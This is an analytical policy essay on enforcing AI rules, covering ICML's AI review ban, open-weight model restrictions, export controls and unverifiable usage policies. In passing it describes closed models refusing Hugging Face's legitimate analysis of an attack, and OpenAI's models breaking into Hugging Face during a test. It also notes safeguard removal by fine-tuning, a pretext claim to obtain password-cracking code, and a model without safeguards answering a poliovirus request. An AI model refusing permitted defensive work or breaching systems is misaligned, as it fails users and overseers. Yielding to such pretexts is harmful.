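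Honest reviewers could also lose credit. ICML gave its top reviewers awards and free registration, and a reviewer with less polished prose might miss out. Supervisors' ratings barely differed between the two policies in the experiment, which suggests that this loss was small or zero. Software is different because contributors often compete to fix the same problem. A rival who secretly uses AI may submit a fix before someone who writes one by hand, and receive the credit.

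A volunteer programmer who dislikes a ban can work on another project, since nearly all popular projects either allow AI or have no policy. Those who stay have accepted the ban in a fairly strong sense. Reviewers have less freedom. ICML requires authors to nominate a reviewer for each paper and expects anyone who submits four or more papers to help run the conference, usually by reviewing. Authors who wanted AI-free reviews of their own work also had to be willing to review without AI. This is fair, and respondents to the organisers' survey thought so too, but some people may have agreed to the ban to protect their papers rather than because they wanted to review without AI.

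Compliance seems to be higher among people who chose the rule. Pangram estimates that reviewers who had preferred the ban wrote 59% of their reviews without AI, compared with 47% for those who had only been willing to accept it. In the laboratory experiment with a referendum, people also obeyed a mildly enforced rule if they had voted for it. But reviewers who prefer a ban probably use less AI anyway. ICML randomised the policy but not reviewers' preferences, so its results can't separate the effect of consent from reviewers' existing habits.

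Consent makes the burden fairer. People who would lose the most time can opt out, and those who remain have chosen to accept the rule. But consent doesn't protect them from colleagues who agree to the same terms and then break them. A reviewer may give up ten hours because she expects others to do the same, while some of them use AI anyway.

Authors who had asked for AI-free reviews also received far fewer of them than the ban promised. They had agreed to review without AI in return, but according to Pangram, only about 51% of the reviews they received were written by a human alone. The share was 37% for authors who had allowed the permissive policy and stayed under it, so the ban did somewhat increase the share of human-written reviews.

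## Restrictions on open-weight models

When ICML caught a reviewer breaking its ban, it could delete the review and reject the reviewer's paper. A developer has no comparable leverage over people who have already downloaded its model. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) point out in *Beyond the Binary* that these users can also bypass the model's safeguards with further training or carefully worded prompts. In July 2026, US officials acknowledged that they could not realistically remove or block Chinese models that people had already downloaded and were running themselves, according to Open Source For You's *Open-Weight AI Leaves Washington Facing A Ban It Cannot Enforce*.

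A government can still restrict the publication of weights, the companies that host them, their commercial use or their private use. How well each restriction works depends mainly on how many people have to obey it and whether the government can find them.

### Where a restriction can apply

Before publication, a single company usually holds the weights, so a government knows whom to address. It would almost certainly detect a breach, since the release would be obvious to everyone within hours. Once the weights are out, a ban on publishing weights can only affect future models.

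The United States can't control most decisions to release capable open-weight models. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) notes that most of these models, including Kimi K3, GLM 5.3 and DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, come from Chinese companies. China's government could stop the releases, but it hadn't decided whether to do so when *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) examined the question in August. In a speech in July, Xi Jinping had called for both open source and "security and controllability".

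Banning American developers from publishing model weights raises a constitutional problem. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) says the First Amendment probably doesn't protect weights, but it still classes restrictions on releasing open models as a prior restraint, the legal term for requiring official permission to publish. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) calls it unclear whether weights are speech and proposes building free-speech protections into any licensing system regardless. The Biden administration avoided the issue in its export rule of January 2025, which, according to *The Open Weight Paradox*, covered certain closed weights but excluded published ones.

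Hosts are the next point of control. They include cloud companies that rent out computers, services that run a model and sell access to it, and Hugging Face, where developers post weights for others to download. There are few large hosts, and many are American. Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, argues that a ban could therefore bind companies and hosts even if individuals still downloaded the models. In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) says that bad actors would need a platform such as Hugging Face or servers from a company such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft, all of which US law can reach.

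The size of the best models supports this argument. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even at half a byte each, the weights fill 1.4 terabytes, or the memory of 18 AI chips with 80 gigabytes each. Few people have that much hardware at home. But a customer who rents a bare machine from a cloud company can load any files onto it, and the company won't normally inspect them. Other open-weight models are small enough to run on a personal device, with no host involved after the download.

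Commercial use is easier to detect than private use because customers, auditors and former employees can reveal it. It is already public that Airbnb's customer service agent uses Qwen, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and that Composer 2, a model in the coding tool Cursor, was built on a version of Kimi. A large company has far more to lose than an anonymous user. Still, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House select committee on China, found that American companies already use Chinese models widely and that much of this use is hard to track. A firm that buys software may not know which model its supplier started from.

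Private use of an open-weight model is as hard to observe as an employee's use of a chatbot on their own phone, and harder if the model runs offline. A ban on such use depends almost entirely on the user's conscience.

### Licence terms

Developers can also write restrictions into the licence. Meta's Llama models came with a policy that forbade military use. In November 2024, Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, including some from the Chinese army's Academy of Military Science, had used an early Llama model to build ChatBIT, a chatbot for military intelligence work. Meta said any such use was unauthorised.

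The researchers had described ChatBIT in a published paper, so its use of Llama was easy to detect. But Meta had no account to close and no realistic way to penalise a Chinese military institute, whether or not a court would have upheld the licence. Within days, Meta announced that it would make Llama available to American defence agencies and their contractors, which made it hard to read the ban as a statement that the technology was unfit for war.

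Other licence terms exclude users by region. Meta's licence for the versions of Llama 3.2 that could interpret images granted no rights to people domiciled in the European Union or companies based there. A European bank's lawyers would take that seriously, but a student in Lyon could download a copy that someone else had posted and might never see the clause.

Licence terms often disappear as people copy and modify a model. In *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, Jewitt and colleagues (2025) traced licences across 1.6 million models and 140,000 software projects. In 35.5% of cases where a project incorporated a model, the project dropped the model's restrictive clauses by releasing the result under a permissive licence. At that rate, about 42% of copies would still carry the original terms after two rounds of copying. Laufer and colleagues (2025) studied nearly two million models on Hugging Face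 and found that modified versions tended to have more permissive licences than the originals, often in breach of the original terms.

When someone copies a model and deletes a prohibition from its licence, this weakens the licence's expressive effect as well as its legal force. Later users can't respect a prohibition that was deleted before they got their copy, and many of the people who delete it may never have read it themselves.

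### What Washington considered in 2026

The American debate became urgent in July 2026, when Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3. US officials accused the company of large-scale distillation of American models, which means training its own model on their answers. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that sanctions were "on the table". Another option was the Entity List, a Commerce Department register of foreign organisations that Americans may not supply with controlled goods or technology without a licence. In *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, Uren (2026) wrote that it seemed certain some Chinese companies would join the list.

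*Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reported that this had not happened by October. In mid-November, Reuters reported that officials had still not restricted or punished Chinese AI companies. Its article, *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), described a milder plan under discussion at the Treasury and the White House science office, which would require companies such as Airbnb to state on their websites that they use Chinese models. It wasn't clear whether the idea had much support or would become a formal rule.

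*The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), drawing on reporting by Axios, lists several other measures that officials had considered. The National Security Agency and the White House cyber office discussed public warnings about the models' security. A proposed executive order would have made American hosts guarantee the security of Chinese models and accept liability if attackers compromised them. The Commerce Department circulated draft rules against Chinese open-source models under its supply-chain powers, but these stalled when other officials objected that they would harm innovation.

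An Entity List designation may also do less than its supporters expect. The list mainly governs what Americans send to a company, and someone who downloads published weights sends the developer almost nothing. The designation could deter firms from using Chinese models, but it does not obviously ban their use.

Congress has acted only on government purchasing. The fiscal 2026 defence act contains the first statutory US ban on specific foreign AI products and names DeepSeek, according to AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions*. Tech Policy Press' *The Good, Bad, and Really Weird AI Provisions* adds that the bill barred intelligence agencies from using DeepSeek. The Senate's proposal for the following year would extend the Defense Department's ban to models associated with ten companies, including Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Tencent. Zhou reports that it would also cover "derivative models",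 whose weights or training outputs come substantially from a restricted model. The China FIREWALL Act, introduced in the House on 1 October, would apply a similar rule to the whole federal government and to software that vendors build on Chinese models. Both were still proposals in October.

The government can enforce these rules better than a general ban because it controls its own computers and can refuse to pay a contractor who lies. Even so, Reuters had reported in September that a federal website was using an Alibaba model to help people search proposed regulations.

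The House committees published their joint report on 20 November. Its recommendations include building an American alternative and, under the heading "Know What Is Running", finding out where Chinese models are in use. As of late November, then, American companies and individuals could still lawfully download and run Chinese open-weight models.

### Where export controls can work

The US government can withdraw a hosted model almost at once. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) begins with this episode. It argues that export controls can still work,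 but only at the right chokepoints, because developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights.

Even the control over hosted models had an uncertain legal basis. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog questioned whether access to a model counted as an export under the existing rules.

Governments can also restrict the computing power used to develop models. On 16 November, the Commerce Department restricted remote access to advanced American chips, which Chinese companies had been renting in foreign data centres. Tang (2026), in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*, reports that overseas data centres serving companies from China, Russia, Iran and certain other countries must now identify their end users. Sales of chips to Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries with a high risk of diversion will need additional licences. A data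 centre is a large building with a known owner, so this rule is much easier to check than one on downloaded files. It may weaken or delay future Chinese models, but it doesn't affect those already published.

American AI companies can also make distillation harder. According to Zhou, Anthropic said in October that new technical measures had cut the volume of reasoning outsiders could extract from its models by 90% to 99%. People disagree about how much this slows Chinese developers. Uren quotes Dean Ball, an OpenAI strategist, who did not think distillation could explain away Kimi K3's performance.

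Other writers doubt that denial works at all. An article in Lawfare called the idea that it keeps the United States ahead a fallacy. Another in Just Security objected that export controls on open models would require developers to check their customers' identities, which would end the open access that lets anyone download a model without identifying themselves, while doing little about misuse at home.

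### Who would obey a ban

The usual reply to Mollick and MacCarthy is that a ban stops the wrong people. MacCarthy quotes the reporter Tony Peng, who says an American ban would stop legitimate companies and researchers while "bad actors abroad would simply download" the weights. This is an extreme form of selective compliance, because the people who ignore the ban are the ones it is meant to stop.

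MacCarthy answers that people make the same objection to gun bans, yet these bans have improved public safety. He also points to the laws on copyright infringement and child sexual abuse material, which are worth having even though criminals break them. He argues that a ban would push the models onto the dark web, where ordinary companies wouldn't look for them. He accepts that foreign hosts and users are a real gap and suggests closing it through cooperation with China.

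The comparison with guns is weaker than it looks because a smuggler has to bring in every gun separately, whereas one copy of a model can supply everyone who wants it. Child sexual abuse material is a better comparison because it too consists of files that people can copy endlessly. But it has no lawful users for a ban to harm, while open-weight models have many. In July 2026, the start-up investor Y Combinator and 178 other founders and companies cited a survey in which nearly half of the founders used open-weight models in their products. Those founders signed up to oppose restrictions, or belong to the network of an investor that does, so they may not represent start-ups in general.

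A small calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose a model brings 1,000 lawful users a benefit of 1 each, and 10 malicious users each cause harm of 50 with it. The government bans it, and 95% of the lawful users and 5% of the malicious ones obey. Lawful users lose a benefit of 950. On average half a malicious user gives up, which averts harm of 25. If h is the harm each malicious user would cause, and s is the share of the lost benefit that other models replace, the ban breaks even when

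0.5 × h = 950 × (1 − s)

With no substitutes, the ban would break even only if each malicious user caused harm of 1,900, which is 38 times the assumed h of 50. If h stayed at 50, substitutes would have to replace about 97% of the benefit that lawful users lost. Smaller changes to both assumptions would also be enough. If other models replaced 80% of the lost benefit, the ban would break even at a harm of 380 per malicious user.

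Evasion only partly explains why the ban fails here. If all ten malicious users obeyed, it would still cause losses of 950 to avert harm of 500, so anyone who accepts these numbers should oppose even a perfectly enforceable ban.

The numbers could be quite different for a model that helps people make biological weapons. MacCarthy describes how Andrew Yoon, of the nonprofit CivAI, prompted a Chinese open-weight model without its safeguards for a way to make poliovirus in order to start a pandemic, and got an answer. This doesn't show that the answer would work, but suppose each malicious user had a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing harm of 1.9 million. The average harm per malicious user would then be 1,900, and the ban would break even. It would still leave 95% of the danger in place, so a government would be seriously mistaken to feel safe after passing it.

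MacCarthy wants to ban only models that have failed a safety assessment, and he calls a general ban on open models a terrible idea. His proposal therefore applies where h is likely to be highest, and lawful users could switch to models that had passed. The quality of those substitutes is less certain. American open-weight models include Nvidia's Nemotron, Meta's Muse Glimmer and Reflection AI's Beam, but the House committees concluded that the United States lacks a competitive alternative at the price and performance the market demands. Malicious users can switch too, and if they can do nearly as much damage with another model, even the 25 in the example is too high.

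Some lawful users also prevent harm. In July 2026, after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test, Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with leading closed models. The models' safeguards blocked the work because the providers couldn't tell a defender from an attacker. Hugging Face instead ran the Chinese model GLM 5.2 on its own machines and went through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours rather than days, according to Uren. An American security team is the sort of user that would obey a ban.

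### Limits on hosts and delays before release

The result improves if the restriction reaches malicious users who can't run the model without help. Suppose half of malicious users lack the hardware and give up when American hosts drop the model. The rule then averts harm of 250. If lawful users still lose 950, the rule breaks even once substitutes replace about 74% of that loss. If half of the users who would have given up find a foreign host instead, substitutes must replace about 87%, so MacCarthy's concern about offshore facilities is justified.

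A narrower rule might do better. It would let hosts keep the original model but require them to refuse copies with the safeguards removed. If only 5% of lawful users need such copies, perhaps for security research, the cost is at most 50 and the rule could easily be worthwhile. It wouldn't stop anyone from removing the safeguards at home, which MacCarthy says sometimes takes only minutes. Hosts would also need a way to recognise an altered copy under a new name. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026), which opposes export controls on AI, also argues that the firms that provide access to models are often the best placed to act.

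One advantage of delaying publication is that nobody outside the company can break the rule before the weights are public. Suppose the figures in the example cover one year. A six-month delay then deprives lawful users of 500 in benefits, or 250 if an older model gives them half the benefit in the meantime. If malicious users do the same damage six months later, the delay achieves nothing lasting. But suppose 80% of the harm, or 400, comes from attacks on software flaws that defenders could find and repair during those months. The delay is then worthwhile if lawful users can fall back on the older model and lose only 250, but not if they lose the full 500.

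Britain's AI Security Institute estimated in July that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed models in hacking ability, which gives defenders some time. Delaying open-weight releases further would give them more, provided they could use the closed models, but Hugging Face found that it couldn't. In *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory*, Schiffer (2026) allows that export controls may buy time but thinks they can't contain models that have already spread. Only China can directly delay the release of a Chinese model. The United States could delay American releases, such as Meta's planned release of the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, but its voluntary safety reviews apparently exclude open-weight models.

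### When the lawful firms are the target

These calculations are based on the assumption that a ban is meant to prevent misuse. Many supporters of restrictions are more worried that American firms will come to depend on China. In *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, Sharma (2026) likens the strategy behind the free models to that of Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company. Developers give away the weights and profit from the products and services around them. If the goal is to prevent dependence, a ban that only law-abiding companies obey would achieve most of what these supporters want.

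Those who support restrictions because firms depend on Chinese models need to show that dependence on a downloaded model does harm. Alibaba can't switch off a copy of Qwen that runs on an American server. Airbnb told Reuters that it uses Chinese models only through approved US providers, which keep data and operations separate. Representative John Moolenaar, who chairs the select committee on China, replied that risks remain even when firms run the models on their own infrastructure, and the House report warns that ordinary tests may miss differences in the models' behaviour and security. Firms could also rely on future releases that never arrive or are no longer free.

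Writing for the Atlantic Council, JP Schnapper-Casteras argued that the government should regulate "conduct, not code". It could prosecute fraud and trade-secret theft, restrict access to chips, and decline to buy particular products without forbidding private companies to run published weights. He asked how a ban would treat a Chinese model that an American start-up had improved, or a derivative hosted in Europe. He is a partner in a venture capital firm with AI investments, so he has an interest in the outcome. So do Microsoft, Nvidia, Dell and the other companies that argued in an open letter the same month that open-weight models strengthen competition. A source told Axios that leading AI laboratories or their allies lobby for a ban on open-weight models every three to five months.

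### Discouragement without a ban

According to Axios, officials had come to favour discouraging Chinese models over banning them, using purchasing rules, public warnings and the threat of the Entity List. One source called this "slower and more durable" than a ban. In September, Congress also advanced a bill to promote American open-source models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones (The Star, *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race*, 2026).

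Compulsory disclosure would work mainly through reputation, because customers could see which models a firm uses and the firm would have to consider their disapproval. Suppose a company saves $2 million a year by using Kimi instead of an American model. It would switch to the American model if disclosing its use of Kimi would cost it $3 million a year in lost business, but would keep Kimi if the loss would be only $500,000. Airbnb already seems to feel some pressure, since it stressed that its AI runs "overwhelmingly on U.S.-origin models".

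The plan could also backfire, as in Bénabou and Tirole's model. In October, the three most popular models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, were Chinese. If hundreds of respected companies post the same notice, readers may conclude that using Chinese AI is normal, and the stigma would fade. Disclosure is partly unenforceable too, because a firm that runs a model internally can leave it off the list, and an honest firm may not know what its suppliers use.

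An earlier warning about Chinese technology failed. In 2012, the House intelligence committee called equipment from Huawei and its competitor ZTE a direct threat to American networks. According to the foreword to the House report, carriers, mostly small and rural ones, kept buying it because it was cheap and it worked. Congress later spent billions of dollars to have it removed. Replacing a model is usually much easier than replacing the equipment on a phone mast, so a late change of policy would cost less this time. But buyers face the same temptation, because Chinese models are cheaper than those of OpenAI and Anthropic.

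Purchasing rules probably have more force. A software company that sells to both the Pentagon and private customers may drop Chinese models from all its products rather than maintain two versions. Zhou expects such a chilling effect among contractors and firms in regulated industries, though these firms can at least read the rule to see what it covers.

Threats and private hints are harder to challenge than formal rules, which an agency usually has to explain, open to comment and defend in court. MacCarthy calls the government's safety reviews of closed models "voluntary in name only", because a company that refuses to cooperate risks export controls or some other intervention. If an official hints that a company might be added to the Entity List, the company's customers may leave before there is any decision for a judge to review.

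In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that officials may not coerce private companies into punishing or suppressing speech on the government's behalf. Whether this protects a host that drops a model under pressure depends partly on whether weights are speech, which Vagle leaves open. The host would also have to bring the case. A cloud company with large federal contracts may well decide that one Chinese model isn't worth a lawsuit, and the start-ups that used it would then lose access even though the government hadn't banned it.

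## Usage policies that providers cannot verify

Unlike a developer that has published its weights, a company that runs its model on its own servers can read requests, refuse them and close accounts. But many rules in its usage policy concern who the user is or how its answers are used, and the company usually has to take the user's word for both.

### What a provider can see

A provider normally has the text of each prompt and answer, the customer's payment details, and a log of when the account sends requests. It has less when people can use the service without logging in, as they could with a version of ChatGPT in October 2024 (Henderson and Lemley, 2025, *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*).

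Providers mostly have to guess at other facts about the user. A VPN can disguise someone's location, and anyone can claim to be a nurse. A model that refuses to write a password-cracking tool may agree if the user claims to be teaching a class on computer security, and some users who say this are telling the truth. Even a careful reader may be unable to tell the purpose from the text, since a phishing email can look exactly like a genuine one.

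Suppose 1 in 1,000 people who want help testing passwords plans to break into someone else's network, and all the requests look alike. Closing every such account would shut out 999 honest users for each criminal, but if the provider closes none, its rule against hacking works only if the criminal chooses to obey it.

In some deployments, the provider has no record of what users asked. It may have agreed not to keep a business customer's requests, or supplied a model for a network that its own staff can't enter. Keeping records for longer would help with enforcement, but Henderson and Lemley point out that someone would have to examine potentially confidential material. A hospital might refuse to send patients' notes to a company that kept them for that purpose.

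### Rules that depend on hidden facts

*Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Davidson, Burnat and colleagues, 2026) compares the terms that Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI had in force in November 2025, grouping the restrictions into fifteen categories. Anthropic's terms cover all fifteen, while xAI's cover seven. Only four appear in all five companies' terms: illegal activity, incitement to violence or hatred, harm to children, and abuse of the service itself.

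These categories follow the subject of each rule. The table sorts some of the same rules by what a provider could verify.

| Rule | What the provider can see | What it usually can't see |
|---|---|---|
| No sexually explicit content or incitement to violence | The request and the answer, which mostly settle the matter | Occasionally the context, such as research |
| No attacks on computer systems | Code and technical questions | Whether the system's owner gave permission |
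| No passing off AI content as human work (Google) | The content | Where the user publishes it, and under whose name |
| No inferring people's emotions, except for medical or safety reasons (Anthropic) | The material and the request | The real reason for the request |
| No national security work without approval (OpenAI) | The request and the account holder | Whom the account holder is working for |
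| Qualified human review of medical or legal output | The draft | Whether anyone reads it |

A provider can enforce rules on explicit content fairly well by training the model to refuse or by scanning its answers, but only if it chooses to. Between 25 December 2025 and early January 2026, users of xAI's Grok made at least 20,000 sexualised images of women and children without their consent. xAI's own terms prohibited the images of children, and better detection would not have solved the problem, because the company could already see what its model produced. Davidson and colleagues wrote in January that xAI had promised to suspend offenders but that little had been done to stop them, and that users, rather than xAI's internal checks, appeared to have raised the alarm.

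Anthropic's terms treat law, healthcare, insurance, employment and several other fields as high-risk. A business that uses Claude in these fields for advice or decisions that directly affect people must have a qualified professional review the output first, and must tell those people that it uses AI. Google, OpenAI and xAI have their own requirements for high-stakes uses.

A clinic might have a model draft 150 letters to patients a day. A doctor who spends four minutes checking each letter needs ten hours, while one who glances at each for 20 seconds needs 50 minutes. The provider receives the same 150 requests either way. It could ask the clinic to record every approval, but the record would show only that the doctor clicked to approve each letter.

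If a bad letter harms someone, the patient or a regulator will probably find out before the AI provider does. The lawyers who cited cases invented by ChatGPT in court filings had skipped this kind of review, and judges punished them under the courts' own rules.

Providers have also sent mixed messages. Henderson and Lemley found that models answered requests for medical, legal and financial advice even where the terms restricted it. OpenAI states in its terms that it does not intend its services for diagnosis or treatment, but in January 2026 it launched ChatGPT Health and reported that over 230 million people a week asked ChatGPT about health and wellness. Most of them presumably had no doctor at hand to review the answer. Davidson and colleagues argue that companies are using their terms to shift responsibility onto users. A provider can say that anyone who relied on an unchecked answer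 broke the rules, much as an employer can disown a worker who used a forbidden chatbot.

The requirement probably still does some good. A hospital's lawyers are likely to read it and may add a review step the hospital hadn't planned. Like the contractor in Nadler's example, they are looking for the rule so that they can follow it.

### What the loss of an account deters

Providers usually punish violations by closing accounts. In January 2024 OpenAI banned the developer of a chatbot that imitated Dean Phillips, a US presidential candidate, and cited its usage policies. A published rule makes such a decision easier to defend, because the customer can't say the provider invented the objection afterwards.

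How much a suspension hurts depends on the customer. Someone who gains $200 from a forbidden use and can open another account for $20 won't stop even if the provider catches every violation. A company whose product runs on the model might lose $1 million if the provider cut it off, so a chance of just over 0.02% of being caught would deter it from the same violation. Suspension therefore works best on established businesses, which were probably the least likely to run a scam. The provider would have to go to court to impose a heavier penalty on anyone else.

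### Why the terms are weak in court

Henderson, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, think American courts would refuse to enforce many of these terms. Their argument starts with copyright. Copying a program without permission infringes its copyright, so a software company can attach conditions to that permission, such as a ban on commercial use. Where there is no copyright, users don't need permission, so the conditions don't bind them.

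US copyright law requires a human author. The Copyright Office compares a prompt to instructions for a commissioned artist, and it usually won't register what a model produces in response. If anyone owns part of an answer, it is probably a user who contributed something creative. Most providers' terms give any rights in the output to the user anyway.

Copyright probably doesn't protect the model's weights either. Engineers choose the data and the training method, but an automated process sets the billions of numbers, and copyright doesn't protect a purely functional process. A developer could argue that the weights are a compilation of its training data, but it rarely owns that data, and it would be conceding a point that authors have made against AI companies in court. Copyright probably does protect the software that runs the model, but other programmers can write a replacement.

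Providers are left with contract law. Most American courts enforce terms that a user accepted by clicking "I agree", but they are much less willing to enforce terms behind an inconspicuous link. Even a valid contract binds only the people who made it. If a user posts a thousand of a model's answers online, a rival company that never accepted the terms can train on them without breaching the contract.

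Federal copyright law may also override the contract, which lawyers call preemption. Courts disagree about how far this goes. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), one federal appeals court held that an agreement between two parties is different enough from copyright to survive. In 2022 another rejected a claim by Genius, a website that published song lyrics it didn't own, that Google had breached its terms by copying its transcriptions. The court held that Genius was trying to control copying, which is a matter for copyright law. In 2024 a federal judge in California ruled against the social network X, which had used its terms to sue a company that collected and sold public posts. He wrote that X was trying to create a "private copyright system".

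A ban on training rival models closely resembles the rule that Genius tried to enforce, so Henderson and Lemley consider it the least likely to survive. Rules against impersonation or malicious code have a better chance, since they protect privacy or safety and have less to do with copying. Hacking laws give providers little help, because the Supreme Court held in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) that someone with lawful access to a computer system doesn't break the main federal hacking law merely by using that access for a forbidden purpose.

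As of early 2025, Henderson and Lemley knew of no developer that had sued for damages or an injunction over these restrictions, despite plain violations. They doubt that cost was the reason, because the developers include some of the world's largest companies. But a lawsuit could backfire. AI companies train models on web pages, sometimes against the websites' terms, and defend this as fair use. If one persuaded a court to enforce its terms against a rival, websites could use the ruling against that company. If it lost, the precedent could weaken every developer's terms.

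Henderson and Lemley mostly welcome this weakness. They don't think a company should be able to create something like a copyright by posting a web page, and they see hypocrisy in training on other people's work while forbidding others to learn from the result. They are more torn about terms against fraud or other dangerous uses. A company can also forbid hate speech that the First Amendment stops American governments from banning. But they would rather see legislatures decide which uses to prohibit and developers put more effort into technical safeguards.

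A statute would apply even to people who never accepted the provider's terms, though it wouldn't help the provider see a user's purpose. The police can also search a suspect's phone and bank records as well as the chat logs, and the threat of prison is much harder to ignore than the loss of a $20 account.

### Void terms that people obey

A term that no court would enforce can still change behaviour, because most people don't know it is void. California refused to recognise non-compete clauses in employment contracts as early as 1872. Employers kept using them, and the clauses still intimidate workers, according to *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI* (Newman and Sawicki, 2026).

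Newman and Sawicki examined the terms of 86 generative AI products, focusing on copyright and legal disputes rather than forbidden uses. Every product had terms with several one-sided clauses. The terms required arbitration for 51% of products and barred class actions for 47%. Most set strict limits on the damages a user could recover, in some cases $100, $50 or nothing.

These clauses reinforce one another. Suppose a provider wrongly closes a small firm's account and costs it $5,000. If the terms cap damages at $100 and require the firm to sue in the provider's home state, the firm will probably give up, even if a court would have struck down the cap. A law that voided only the ban on class actions would leave the other obstacles in place. Newman and Sawicki therefore want lawmakers to void the worst terms and consider penalties, such as fines or a presumption of liability, for companies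 that combine many of them. Without a penalty, a company loses nothing by including a void term and benefits whenever the term deters someone.

Fining developers for rules that a court might reject would be riskier when those rules restrict use. To avoid a fine, a developer could stop asking people not to impersonate others, a request that some users would have honoured.

Few people read the terms. Newman and Sawicki cite a study in which 0.2% of internet users clicked through to them. University researchers are probably more likely than most to read them, since their institutions employ lawyers and ethics boards. Davidson and colleagues list several kinds of research that the terms put in doubt. OpenAI forbids national security uses without its approval, but Davidson and colleagues found no direct link for requesting it. Anthropic's rule on inferring emotions could exclude common studies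 of how people feel about politics. A psychologist may not know whether she can let participants believe that a chatbot is human. Outsiders who test a model's safeguards may also break the terms, although these tests are one of the few independent checks on what companies claim.

Some companies have used their terms to intimidate researchers. The image generator Midjourney once warned users who knowingly infringed copyright and cost it money that "we're going to come find You". Researchers investigating whether models reproduce protected images raised concerns, and Midjourney later removed the passage. Henderson and Lemley also write that AI companies have threatened researchers whose results the companies disliked, claiming that the work broke their terms. Nobody seems to have counted how many studies researchers have dropped for this reason, so the damage could be small. But these clauses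 will do little to deter people committing fraud, even when they worry a university's lawyers.

Policymakers can make the opposite mistake of expecting too much from the terms. In 2024 a US government agency asked whether open models could make AI systems less fair in fields such as healthcare and criminal justice. Meta answered in part that its Llama 2 policy "prohibits specific high risk use cases".

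California has written a similar assumption into law. Its AI Transparency Act requires companies to put hidden markings in AI-generated content and to make their licensees preserve this feature. A company that learns a licensee has disabled it must revoke the licence within 96 hours. If Henderson and Lemley are right that many of these licences have little legal force, revoking one may change nothing for someone who already has a copy of the model. Legislators who think they have solved the problem may see no need for a law that applies directly to the user.

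### Training rival models on a provider's answers

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI all restrict the use of their models' answers to train competing systems. People have openly ignored such bans for years. In 2023, Stanford researchers built a small model called Alpaca by training Llama on answers they had collected from ChatGPT, and others have published datasets of such answers. Yet some people take the bans seriously. One news report said a prominent researcher had left Google because the company had trained on text from GPT-4, though Google denied training its chatbot on ChatGPT's data.

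A single request rarely reveals a violation. A customer who asks for 50 worked examples may want to teach a class, test a product or train a rival model. Large-scale copying produces many similar requests, so a provider is far more likely to notice it than a skipped medical review. But stopping it is difficult, because a rival abroad can open new accounts when the provider closes the old ones, or train on answers that other people have posted.

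By 2026, American companies and officials were relying less on contracts. Officials considered sanctions against Moonshot AI, and Anthropic adopted technical measures that, by its account, cut the reasoning outsiders could extract by 90% to 99%. A rival that needs a fixed amount of this reasoning must then send 10 to 100 times as many requests, which costs more and makes the pattern easier to spot. The measures mainly reduce the benefit of breaking the rule, so they work without a court and regardless of what the rival thinks of the ban.

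Honest customers may also lose access to a model's reasoning. A doctor who wants to know how a model reached its conclusion has a good reason to read that reasoning, but a provider that can't tell a curious customer from a competitor will treat them alike. In 2024, OpenAI began hiding one model's reasoning from users and threatened to ban people who tried to trick the model into revealing it.

### Who decides how the military uses a model

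The most prominent court fight over a usage policy in 2026 arose after the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, objected to two of Anthropic's restrictions and Anthropic refused to drop them. The dispute did not involve a user secretly breaking the policy.

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a summary of a later court opinion, the company had loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth told the Pentagon to put the words "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept such a term, and Anthropic refused.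 In early March, Hegseth declared that Claude posed a significant supply chain risk, and the Pentagon ordered the removal of Anthropic's products within 180 days.

Under the Department's wording, Congress and the courts set the limits, and in daily practice the Department's own lawyers interpret them. One argument for this wording is that voters can remove a government but not a software supplier. A commander might also worry that a supplier with objections would cut off a system during an operation. Anthropic's wording would have kept two limits in place even where the law had none. The difference could matter for surveillance. If an agency may lawfully buy records of people's movements, a model could turn millions of those records into profiles that no team of analysts would have time to write.

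Neither wording lets outsiders check compliance. A weapon is fully autonomous if no person makes the decision to fire, and a prompt doesn't show whether a person does. A request to match names with addresses may not show whether the people are Americans. On a classified network, the company may not see the request at all. Anthropic would have had to trust the Department or rely on congressional committees, inspectors and whistleblowers, whom the public also depends on to enforce "any lawful use".

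The Department fought hard over terms it could probably have broken unnoticed, perhaps because it expected to comply with them. A large bureaucracy has lawyers who read contracts and officials who would balk at a breach, so the restrictions could have constrained it without any inspection. Or it may have objected in principle to a contractor limiting lawful operations, whether or not it planned to do either of the things the terms prohibited. It is hard to tell because few firsthand accounts of the negotiations exist, as the blogger CDR Salamander complained in *Understand Anthropic vs. Department of War* (2026).

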